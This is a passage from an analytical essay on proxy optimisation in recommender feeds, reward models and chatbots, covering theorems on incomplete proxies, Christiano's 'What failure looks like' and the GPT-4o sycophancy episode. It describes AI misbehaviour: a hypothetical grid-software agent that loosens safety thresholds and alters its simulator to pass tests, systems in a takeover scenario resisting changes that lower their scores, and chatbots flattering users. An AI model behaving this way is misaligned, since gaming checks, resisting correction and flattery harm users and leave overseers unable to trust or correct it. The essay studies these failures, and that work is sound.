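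The survey might show that the pantry's 50-year-old customers regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes mostly don't. The pantry could then apply these findings to other customers without asking them. This works only if the people who answer the survey resemble those who don't, and if the relationship between clicks and ratings stays the same after the ranking changes.

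Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes such a system for short videos. Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers, "How well does this video match your interests?" and weights the answers to correct for differences in who responds. Only 48.3% of the matches identified by the company's earlier rules, which inferred interests from behaviour, were real, compared with 63.2% for the survey model. Because survey answers are sparse, the model also uses Meta's existing predictions of behaviour as inputs. Meta gives videos with high scores a modest boost and moves those with low scores down, and it found that more users kept coming back.

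However, the survey question may not catch the original problem. Someone who can't stop eating Doritos could truthfully say that Doritos match her interests. Asking whether she was glad she ate them would be a better test.

Other companies have tried similar methods, but often judged them by engagement. *MTRec* (2025) is designed to infer users' "mental reward" from their behaviour. The evidence for it is a live test on a short-video platform, in which average viewing time rose by about 7%. In the two-system model, viewing time also rises when a feed becomes more moreish, so this result doesn't show that users were more satisfied.

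*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) provides better evidence. In a seven-day test of a ranking trained partly on questionnaires, both questionnaire answers and viewing time improved. However, the measure of success was close to the training target, and a week is too short to see whether people eventually give up the app. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) assumes that satisfaction labels are themselves biased and adds a correction to the same questionnaire-based ranking. In another seven-day test, the correction increased retention, viewing time, likes and comments. These all measure behaviour, so it remains unclear how much of the bias the correction removed.

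### An anchor for the other signals

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) proposed a method that needs no survey and applied it to notifications sent to millions of Twitter users. The method treats value as a hidden variable, *V*, which is 1 if the user values a notification and 0 otherwise. It uses an anchor, a behaviour whose meaning the designer already knows, to infer what the other behaviours mean. The anchor in this study was pressing the "See less often" button, which the method assumes nobody does for a notification they value.

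As a simplified example, suppose users value half of all notifications and press the button on 2% of those they don't value. If they press it on 0.2% of the notifications they reply to, then a tenth of those notifications must be unwanted, because 0.2 is a tenth of 2. A reply would therefore mean a 90% chance that the user values the notification. The same calculation can show how strongly other behaviours indicate value, even though few people press the button.

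Besides having a known meaning, the anchor must satisfy three conditions. First, it must carry information about value whatever else the user has done. Second, no other recorded behaviour may depend on it, which is a reasonable assumption for a button that people press last. Third, once someone has pressed it, its meaning must not depend on what they did beforehand, so pressing the button after opening a notification must be as strong a sign of dislike as pressing it without opening the notification.

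The designer also has to specify which behaviours influence which others, and can get this wrong. People often open a notification before deciding that they don't want more like it. If they pressed the button on 3% of the notifications they opened, the arithmetic above would imply that 150% of opened notifications are unwanted, so the probability that an opened one is valued would be −50%.

Milli and colleagues got impossible results like this from their simplest model, which ignored all links between behaviours. A second model included required steps, such as opening a tweet before replying to it. Their full model also allowed for people's tendency to open or click on a notification before pressing the button. The table gives each model's probability that a user values a notification, given one behaviour and a starting probability of 0.5.

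| Behaviour | No links | Required steps only | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opting out of notifications | −99.74 | −0.93 | −0.07 |
| Clicking | −1.19 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Replying | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Marking as a favourite | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Lingering over 20 seconds | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.99 |

A designer who sees a negative probability at least knows that something is wrong. The middle column is more worrying because most of its numbers look normal, but they imply that clicking on a notification is a sign of not valuing it. The researchers caught the error because they had a good idea of what clicks ought to mean.

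Even the full model relies on some bold assumptions. To estimate how often people open notifications they value, Milli and colleagues compared notifications Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. They describe this method as rough and say it needs care.

The full model also treats lingering for 20 seconds as better evidence of value than marking a tweet as a favourite. That may be right, since people use favourites to bookmark tweets or to end conversations. But people also linger over things that infuriate or tempt them, and may not think to dismiss them afterwards. If they rarely dismiss content they regret, the method will count temptation as value, because the anchor provides little evidence of value where behaviour is most misleading.

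### Are stated preferences any better?

Answering a survey is also behaviour, and it has its own distortions. People get tired and may give answers that reflect well on them. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, found that their views about an ideal news feed partly reflected what they thought other people should see. Such views express a real value but are a poor guide to what one person wants to read. Participants also judged feeds as a whole, weighing the balance of perspectives, which a survey about individual posts would miss.

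Considered answers are not always better for society either. In the Twitter audit, Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets the user most wanted out of the roughly 20 they had rated. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the user's opponents stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preference would have reduced racial favouritism on Facebook, but it increased political favouritism on Twitter, apparently because people prefer their own political side even on reflection.

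This result may partly reflect the small pool of tweets, about half of which came from the engagement ranking. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if there had been more of them. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, hostility fell substantially without increasing exposure to the user's own side.

Kleinberg and colleagues also note that automatic responses can be better than considered ones in predictable situations where people have had plenty of practice. The two-system model stipulates that system 2 is right, but someone who says she wants documentaries and watches cookery programmes after a long shift may know what relaxes her. Behaviour is probably not always the better guide, though. In experiments cited by Kleinberg and colleagues, people induced to stay off social media were no less happy without it,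 and some were happier.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users chose the values used to rank their feeds, and the resulting order of posts had no correlation with the order in their engagement-based feeds. This is strong evidence that engagement doesn't capture the values people choose, but it doesn't show that they would be happier with their choices after a few months.

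Designers can also improve a feed without inferring what each user wants. Northwestern University (2026) reports a two-month experiment in which researchers compared an engagement feed and a chronological feed with one that ranked posts lower if they were probably toxic or came from extremely frequent posters. They analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. The researchers had already decided that toxicity was bad, so they didn't need to infer it from clicks.

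## What strong optimisation does to values a proxy leaves out

In the two-system model, the user suffers because some content is hard to stop watching. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that a proxy can also harm people who have no such weakness, simply because it leaves out something they care about. This can happen when the things they care about compete for limited resources and a machine optimises the proxy for long enough.

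### A robot with an incomplete goal

In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and wants more of each. True utility measures how good a state of the world is for the person, counting all *L* attributes. The person can change the world only through a robot, which stands for any AI system. The robot's proxy refers to only *J* of the *L* attributes and leaves the rest unmentioned.

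Each attribute has a lower bound, and all attributes draw on a shared budget, so increasing one leaves less of the budget for the others. Within these limits, the robot keeps improving the proxy for as long as it can.

Theorem 1 is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its lower bound. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot has settled on a state in which one of these attributes, such as the variety of posts in a feed, is still above its minimum. Reducing variety slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free part of the budget. The robot could use that to increase an attribute in the proxy and get a higher score, so that state could not have been final.

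The robot need not be hostile to variety, or even have a concept of it, for this argument to hold, but the attributes must compete. If users left a feed that lacked variety and advertising revenue fell as a result, the robot would keep some variety. The model rules out such cases by assuming that a little less of one attribute always allows a little more of another.

Economists study a similar problem in contracts. No contract covers every situation, because the people who write it make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and drafting a clause for everything costs too much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare these causes to designers' errors, hard-to-measure values and engineering costs. However, the robot in their model has only its proxy to guide it, while a builder knows not to knock down the neighbour's fence even if his contract doesn't mention it, and could end up in court if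 he did.

### Four attributes of a feed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the model requires the squares of the four attributes to sum to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use the sum of revenue and engagement quality as their proxy.

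A chronological or random feed would start with plenty of diversity and well-being. Suppose, for illustration, that the four attributes start at (2, 2, 6.5, 6.5), that none can fall below 0, and that the system raises the first two together as the last two fall together.

| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 | 4 | 17 |
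| 4 | 5.83 | 8 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy works well initially because the feed had too little revenue and engagement quality. True utility peaks at 20 and then falls, slowly at first. The last step in the table raises the proxy by only 1% but lowers true utility by nearly two points. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that true utility eventually dropped below its starting level whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

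### When there is no limit to the damage

In the feed example, the damage stops at 14.1. Theorem 2 concerns cases in which it can go on indefinitely. It uses the set of states that are within the budget and have a true utility of at least some level *u*:

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

Here *s* is a state of the world, *U* is true utility, and *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 means that the state is within budget. The theorem requires the set of states that are within budget and have utility of at least *u* to be compact for every *u*. A compact set includes its boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. So anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually pushes it over budget or makes it worse than *u*.

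Optimising any incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm if and only if this condition holds. For any level of utility, however terrible, optimising the proxy will eventually bring true utility down to that level or below if any one of the attributes it omits has a low enough lower bound. This is true whatever method the robot uses.

The philosopher Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, has a simpler example that shows how this happens. The world has two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, and true utility is *x* + *y*. The budget is

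$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

and the proxy is happiness alone. If beauty can't fall below 0, the robot ends with a happiness of about 4.25 and no beauty. If beauty could fall to −100, the robot would take it there, because this would free enough of the budget to raise happiness to 4.32. True utility would be about −96, all for an extra 0.07 of happiness.

Compactness tends to hold when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less, or uses more of the budget, than the one before. It fails in another of Neth's examples, where the budget is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, true utility is *x* + 2*y* and the proxy is *y*. The robot gives up one unit of *x* for each extra unit of *y*, but a unit of *y* is always worth twice as much as a unit of *x*, so the proxy does no harm.

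### Is the world balanced enough for a proxy to hurt it?

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain why proxies fail. It is too weak because it guarantees harm only when lower bounds are low enough. Suppose compactness holds and neither happiness nor beauty can go below 0. Maximising happiness leads to a true utility of 4.25, which is worse than starting at (3, 3), where true utility is 6, but slightly better than starting at (2, 2), where it is 4.

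Compactness is too strong a condition because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth shows this by rescaling *x* + *y* to lie between 0 and 1 while keeping every state in the same order. The rescaled values violate compactness, yet the robot still goes from (3, 3) to the same worse corner. The objection seems right, because whether a proxy harms people shouldn't depend on the scale used to express their values.

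Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best possible state keeps at least one unmentioned feature above its minimum. By Theorem 1, maximising the proxy then can't lead to a best state. Actual Balance holds if some unmentioned feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy is then worse than doing nothing.

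For example, a university department might count publications as a proxy for successful research. Publishing many more papers could be worth a small loss of significance in each. But if no number of insignificant papers would be as good as the department's current research, Actual Balance holds, and maximising the count will eventually do harm.

These conditions also assume less about true utility. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states of the world, and even an incomplete ranking can be enough. Minimal Balance requires only a view about which states are best. Both conditions therefore suit human values better than a theorem that needs a utility function in which the size of the differences between values is meaningful.

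Neth measures the loss by comparing the result with either the best possible state (the ideal proxy loss) or the starting state (the actual proxy loss).

| Example | True utility at start | After maximising the proxy | Best possible | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness and beauty, from (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | 6.64 | 2.4 | 1.75 |
| Happiness and beauty, from (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | 6.64 | 2.4 | −0.25 |
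| The feed | 17 | 14.1 | 20 | 5.9 | 2.9 |

The ideal loss is also the most it would be worth paying to find out true utility and maximise that instead.

Actual Balance is stricter than necessary. The feed doesn't satisfy it, because a state with no community well-being and 5.77 of everything else has a utility of 17.3, slightly above the starting 17. Optimising the proxy still does harm, because it removes diversity as well. The condition only needs to require that every state with *all* the unmentioned features at their minimum is worse than the present.

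Theorem 1 also applies to a proxy that people don't value for itself, such as a step count used in place of health. Health is then the unmentioned feature, and a correlation between steps and health in past data may not hold under strong optimisation of steps. All these results concern the end of the optimisation process and, as Neth acknowledges, don't show how soon the harm begins.

### Correcting the proxy in time

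One remedy is to forbid the robot to change anything that the proxy leaves out. In the feed example, holding diversity and well-being at 6.5 would let the other two rise to about 2.8 each, for a true utility of 18.6. Every gain in the proxy would then be a gain in true utility. However, the designers left well-being out because they could hardly measure it, and they would have to measure it to check that it wasn't changing.

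Another is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true utility that a small increase adds, divided by what the increase costs:

$$\text{sensitivity of attribute } i = \frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

In the feed example, this sensitivity equals 1/(2*s*ᵢ). At the start, it is 0.25 for revenue and engagement quality and 0.08 for diversity and well-being, so the designers were right to use the first two as their proxy. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1. Once optimising the proxy has raised revenue and engagement quality to 6, their sensitivities have fallen to 0.08 and those of diversity and well-being have risen to 0.13, so the designers should switch to a proxy made of diversity and well-being.

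Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the proxy consists of the most sensitive attributes, small improvements in it also improve true utility. A person can therefore keep improving true utility by replacing the proxy often enough, provided the robot changes the world slowly relative to how fast the person reacts, and wastes nothing. A wasteful robot might destroy most of a feed's diversity for a small gain in revenue, and the person could be sure of avoiding a loss only by switching it off immediately. If the robot also holds everything outside the proxy fixed, the person can reach the best possible state by repeatedly having it trade the least sensitive attribute for the most sensitive one.

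Neth objects that anyone who could measure every attribute's sensitivity in every state would already know true utility and wouldn't need a proxy. This is a serious problem, though a person may not need exact sensitivities. People in a noisy town can know that they need quiet more than another bar without putting a number on either. But someone still has to measure quiet to include it in the proxy.

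Designers can also use several proxies and require the system to do well on all of them. This helps if the proxies have different faults. If the feed's designers added a measure of diversity, the system would end at 17.3 instead of 14.1, slightly better than where it began. Well-being would still be 0, because a set of proxies protects only the values that at least one of them measures.

Neth's "chill optimization" requires less, because people need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. They start with the best proxy they can devise, stop when things get worse, and then look for a better proxy. In the feed example, the best point to stop is when the proxy reaches 10. True utility stays within about half a point of its peak while the proxy goes from 8 to 12, so someone with a rough sense of how things are going would probably stop late. The feed would still be better than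 it was at the start if they stopped before the proxy reached about 13.8.

Early stopping is harder in practice than in the example, because harm may take years to appear and a decline may have some other cause, such as a natural disaster. It also depends on the AI system letting people switch it off. Even so, early stopping seems the most practical of these remedies, because people often know that something is getting worse long before they can say what to measure.

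### How much would a safe goal have to contain?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's preferences a designer would have to convey before a very capable system could safely pursue a fixed goal. The goals they consider are consequentialist, meaning they score outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them.

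One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy measures the number of outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. An incompetent agent would have struggled to get any change accepted. The designer could close each loophole after discovering it, but could not list them all in advance.

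Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the outcomes of two robots that are ignorant in different ways. The first, a humanoid robot with an untrained network, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second, a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal, rearranges the world into something nobody wants.

In the simplest version of their theorem, each outcome is either safe or unsafe. Let *q* be the share of outcomes that are safe, *v* the probability of a safe result that the designer insists on, and *p* the chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. Then

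$$\text{bits needed} \ge \frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{q} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}\right]$$

The part in brackets is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. That outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designer needs a list of about 1/*p* alternatives.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries, which no designer could supply. But the amount of information needed depends heavily on the numbers assumed. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, *v* is 99% and *p* is one in a million, the formula gives about 9.8 million bits, or 1.2 megabytes, about the size of a photograph. This is only a minimum, and a designer might need far more, but a minimum this low would not itself stop a designer.

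The formula also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of equally good outcomes and argue that the requirement would still be enormous. Their argument assumes that an agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none, which seems doubtful for broad groups. An agent may be unable to bring about one exact future in which the power stays on and nobody gets hurt, but it can probably bring about some future like that. The theorem gives conditions under which a fixed goal would be dangerous, but we don't know whether real goals meet them.

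Their other main result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, supports limiting optimisation. Under a mild condition, however little the designer conveys, some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation together do better than an ignorant system. The law gives no way to find the right amount. In their model, the limit is a penalty for departing from the ignorant system's behaviour. Companies use a similar penalty when training chatbots, and researchers have measured how far a chatbot can be optimised against its reward model before its answers get worse.

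Restraint also limits how useful a system can be, so Marklund and colleagues suggest that systems keep learning people's preferences while they work. They leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe, and whether their result applies to systems that stop learning before deployment, as many do.

### "You get what you measure"

In *What failure looks like*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) describes what might happen if a whole society ran on proxies. He observes that trial and error works well for anything people can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep those that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it favours goals whose results people can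 measure quickly.

In this scenario, companies, police forces and governments hand more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue profit, reported safety and other goals that are easy to measure. For a while, people notice when a proxy goes wrong and improve it or add a rule, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. Eventually the systems become too complicated for people to follow, so they rely on AI to find the faults too, and judge that AI by another easy measure. People really are getting richer, so they may never all agree that something has gone wrong.

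*Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) gives five reasons why people wouldn't turn back. Companies and governments that held back would lose ground to those that didn't. People who profited from the systems would lobby against restrictions. Others would honestly disagree about whether there was a problem, since the measures would look good. Society would come to depend on the systems and lose the skills to replace them. Finally, the systems might resist any change that lowered their scores. Christiano made a similar point on the podcast AXRP (2021), saying that almost all the "people" doing anything in the world, most of them AI systems, would by then oppose a reversal.

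Clarke's closest precedent is the colonisation of New Zealand. Early contact was mostly peaceful, and trade made Māori better off. Each tribe had good reason to sell land for guns, because tribes without them suffered badly in the Musket Wars, but collectively the tribes lost control of the country. In 1848, buyers acquired over 30% of New Zealand for about NZ$225,000 in today's money, and the British later turned to broken agreements, confiscation and war. The precedent shows how a series of sensible bargains can end in a loss of power. But the British had their own aims, so it fits AI systems that resist correction better than ones that only follow a bad measure.

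CompStat, a system American police departments use to track crime, is a better example of bad measurement. In New York one year, reported crime was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. Clarke, who takes these figures from a podcast, thinks it plausible that the pressure to improve the numbers left cities less safe than they would otherwise have been. People eventually discovered the misreporting, but Clarke worries that a machine-learning system interfering with its own measurements would be harder to catch.

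Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Clarke that networks are easier to inspect than human brains, so replacing people with them need not make an institution harder to understand. Another commenter, Ofer, answered that it is still easier to learn why an editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook showed someone a particular post. For feeds, Ofer's argument is stronger, because one can question the editor. Shah also doubted Clarke's example of biased policing algorithms, arguing that if an algorithm reduced crime and the alternative was biased officers, people might prefer the algorithm even after careful thought. Clarke accepted this but added that using the algorithm could entrench such systems before they became more powerful.

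Tobias Baumann raised a broader objection in a comment on Christiano's post. He argued that people and organisations already chase what is easy to measure, and that a generally intelligent machine should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that AI need not favour easy measures, but he was describing machine learning as it existed, which mostly meant trying many things and repeating what worked. He thought getting beyond this would in some sense require solving the alignment problem. Chatbots have since become good at following vague instructions, which supports Baumann, but their makers still train them partly on ratings.

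Shah, commenting on the same post, expected people to use AI to improve their own reasoning as the systems improved, and so remain able to correct proxies. Carl Shulman, another commenter, thought any intermediate outcome would be unstable. In his view, people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo harms such as Facebook's pursuit of clicks, while people who had lost the power to do this would soon lose almost all control over the future. Christiano thought in 2019 that people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

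It is also unclear how bad the outcome would be. Clarke lists possibilities from slow extinction to lives much better than today's, and thinks Christiano had in mind a world better than the present one in which human values are only one of many influences on the future. In Neth's terms, that world would have a large ideal proxy loss but a negative actual proxy loss, as maximising happiness from (2, 2) does.

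## A chat assistant trained on people's ratings

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people used ChatGPT every week at the time, some for very personal advice.

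### An update that users liked

OpenAI trains its chatbots with several reward signals, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes give a thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, such as those to the model's memory of past conversations, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company called this an early assessment and described no experiment that separated the changes, so it is unknown how much the new signal contributed.

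OpenAI had checked the model in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users, comparing ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| Test for flattery before release | None existed |

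The expert testers were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's written principles for its models well. Some worried about the change in tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported flattery. This looks like a tacit judgement of the kind Polanyi described, because they could tell that something was wrong but couldn't say what. OpenAI relied on good metrics despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

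In hindsight the testers seem right, but their unease was weak evidence if they usually have misgivings about updates that turn out fine. OpenAI didn't say how often that happens. The trial with users was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn, so good ratings partly showed that the training had worked.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

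The company also said that it would test for flattery before releases, let more volunteers try models early, and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when the metrics are good. A flattery test measures something that people had judged tacitly, but it won't catch the next strange behaviour that nobody has named. Letting testers' unease stop a launch could catch that behaviour.

### Turning comparisons into a score

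Thumbs-up buttons rate one answer at a time, but most reward models learn from comparisons between two answers. The usual way to fit them is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0))}}$$

Here *x* is the user's message, *y*₁ and *y*₀ are the answers, and *r* is the score that the reward model gives each answer. Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability it assigns to the raters' choices.

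Suppose a user shares a business plan with a serious flaw. One answer points out the flaw and the other praises the plan. If 60 out of 100 raters prefer the praise, the best-fitting score for the praise is higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. In practice, most pairs of answers get far fewer ratings, so the network has to generalise from what many preferred answers have in common.

The formula is the noisily rational model of people, applied to two options with *β* fixed at 1. It implies that if raters split evenly, the answers must be equally good. It also implies that differences in quality add up, so if raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they should prefer A to C 88% of the time. Real raters can violate both assumptions.

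### Pushing the score too far

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem does not establish how soon a proxy starts to do harm. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this for reward models in 2023. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained other reward models on its preference labels, and optimised a chatbot against these proxies. They could then score the results with the gold model.

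Researchers tracked the gold score against the chatbot's KL divergence, which measures how far its distribution of answers has moved from where it started. The gold score first rose with the square root of the divergence, then levelled off or fell, while the proxy score kept rising. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), they also found that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation but helps less each time.

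Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clear law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. They treat training as picking the best from a large pool of answers whose true quality follows a bell curve, and prove that

$$\text{gain in true quality} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pn)\}}$$

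where *σ* is the spread of quality, *K* is the permitted KL divergence, *n* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of the pool that is relevant to any one message. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this ceiling and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

More comparisons raise the ceiling very slowly. If *p* is 1, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by about 24%. Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons of answers to 1,000 prompts. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

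These experiments probably understate the problem when the raters are human. The gold model's preferences are correct by definition, and the researchers added only random noise to them. The experiments therefore measure how much of the raters' judgement a reward model misses, but not how well that judgement reflects what people care about.

An imperfect reward model can be harmless to optimise. For example, one that gives every answer exactly one point too many still ranks them correctly, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. Errors do damage when they favour particular kinds of answer, and performance can then decline almost immediately. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a legal reasoning model as it was trained against a proxy score. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the score rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50%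 to 33%. By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 questions, the model had gone from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on four. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

### How a mild taste for flattery grows

Researchers knew before the GPT-4o episode that raters like agreement. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) recounts an earlier study in which Sharma and colleagues found that five leading assistants all flattered users, and that people's recorded preferences tended to favour answers matching the user's views over accurate ones. This doesn't explain how a mild preference among raters becomes a strong habit in a chatbot.

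Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked this out for a chatbot that training pushes towards high scores while a penalty keeps it close to its original behaviour. Suppose a user states a false belief, and all agreeing answers score Δ more than all correcting ones. Then

$$\text{new odds of agreeing} = \text{old odds} \times e^{w\Delta}$$

where *w* is the strength of the optimisation. Take the 60–40 split from the business plan, which makes Δ equal to 0.41, and a chatbot that originally agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time. With *w* = 1 it will agree 27% of the time, with *w* = 5 it will agree 65% of the time, and with *w* = 10 it will agree 94% of the time. No rater needs to have a strong preference for flattery.

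When scores vary within each group, flattery increases if agreeing answers have a higher average of *e*^(*wr*), where *r* is the score. This average depends heavily on the highest scores. A reward model could therefore give corrections higher scores on average and still produce a chatbot that flatters under strong optimisation, if a few agreeing answers score extremely well. But a chatbot that initially almost never agreed with false beliefs will change little under moderate optimisation.

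Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps in reward were common in their experiments, and the chatbots' behaviour drifted in every set-up they tried. They propose penalising agreement in the reward just enough to stop flattery from rising above its original level. This requires detecting when the chatbot is agreeing with a user who is wrong, which is feasible for arithmetic but hard for business plans.

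Researchers still treated flattery as an unsolved problem in 2026. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites studies from 2025 in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time and took either side of a moral conflict depending on whose perspective they heard. Most of the failure rates researchers cite come from models of that period, so they are a poor guide to how often assistants flatter in late 2026. The mechanism Shapira and colleagues describe will still operate wherever raters favour agreement and companies optimise for their ratings.

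### Details that raters overlook

Flattery is something raters notice and like. They also miss things. Checking whether an answer is fluent takes a few seconds, while checking its reasoning may take an hour. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) models this by letting attention vary between comparisons:

$$\ln\frac{P(y_1 \text{ preferred})}{P(y_0 \text{ preferred})} = \eta + \beta\,(R_1 - R_0)$$

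*R*₁ and *R*₀ are the values that the rater would give the answers after considering everything relevant. *β* measures how much the rater attends to the difference between them, and *η* is any other tendency, such as picking whichever answer comes first. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that *η* is 0 and *β* is always 1.

A reward model can learn to rank answers in the wrong order even if raters choose the better answer more often than not in every pair. Suppose answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. B and C are almost identical, but C gets a date wrong, which is obvious when they are side by side. A is written quite differently, so it is harder to compare with either of the others. The table uses the numbers from one of Xing's examples and shows what a reward model would learn from many ratings of each pair.

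| Pair | Difference in value | Attention (*β*) | Raters who choose the better answer | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

The best-fitting scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B scores highest because its easy win over C counts for more than its narrow loss to A. More data would not change this, because the percentages in the table are already the raters' long-run choices.

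A more flexible reward model wouldn't solve the problem either. If raters split evenly between two answers, the answers may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that hardly anyone noticed. Xing proves that comparisons alone can't separate value, attention and other tendencies.

Xing's main theorem concerns how much any method can learn. Suppose there are *H* equally likely reward functions, and *d*ₜ is the most that rating *t* can do to tell any two of them apart (formally, a limit on the KL divergence between their predictions for that rating). Then

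$$P(\text{choosing the wrong one}) \ge 1 - \frac{\sum_t d_t + \ln 2}{\ln H}$$

With 1,000 candidates, reducing the error to 10% requires the *d*ₜ to add up to at least 5.5. If each rating contributes 0.01, this takes at least 550 ratings. When attention is low, *d*ₜ is roughly proportional to the square of attention, so raters who are a tenth as attentive would have to supply at least 55,000 ratings. Paying fewer people to rate more carefully may therefore be a better use of money than collecting more ratings.

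To look for signs of this in real votes, Xing analysed 15,001 votes between pairs of 32 models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. If every model had a single score, differences between models would add up as the Bradley–Terry formula requires, but they didn't quite. About 4.2% of the variation took the form of cycles, which no set of scores can represent, compared with an average of 2.5% from chance alone (*p* = 0.008).

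The discrepancy is small, and uneven attention may not be the cause, since combining votes from many people on many kinds of question can also produce cycles. But a small discrepancy isn't very reassuring, because some of the worst errors produce no cycles. If raters give every answer a bonus for sounding confident, the differences between answers still add up perfectly, and the reward model learns the bonus as though it were quality.

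### Facts that raters can't see

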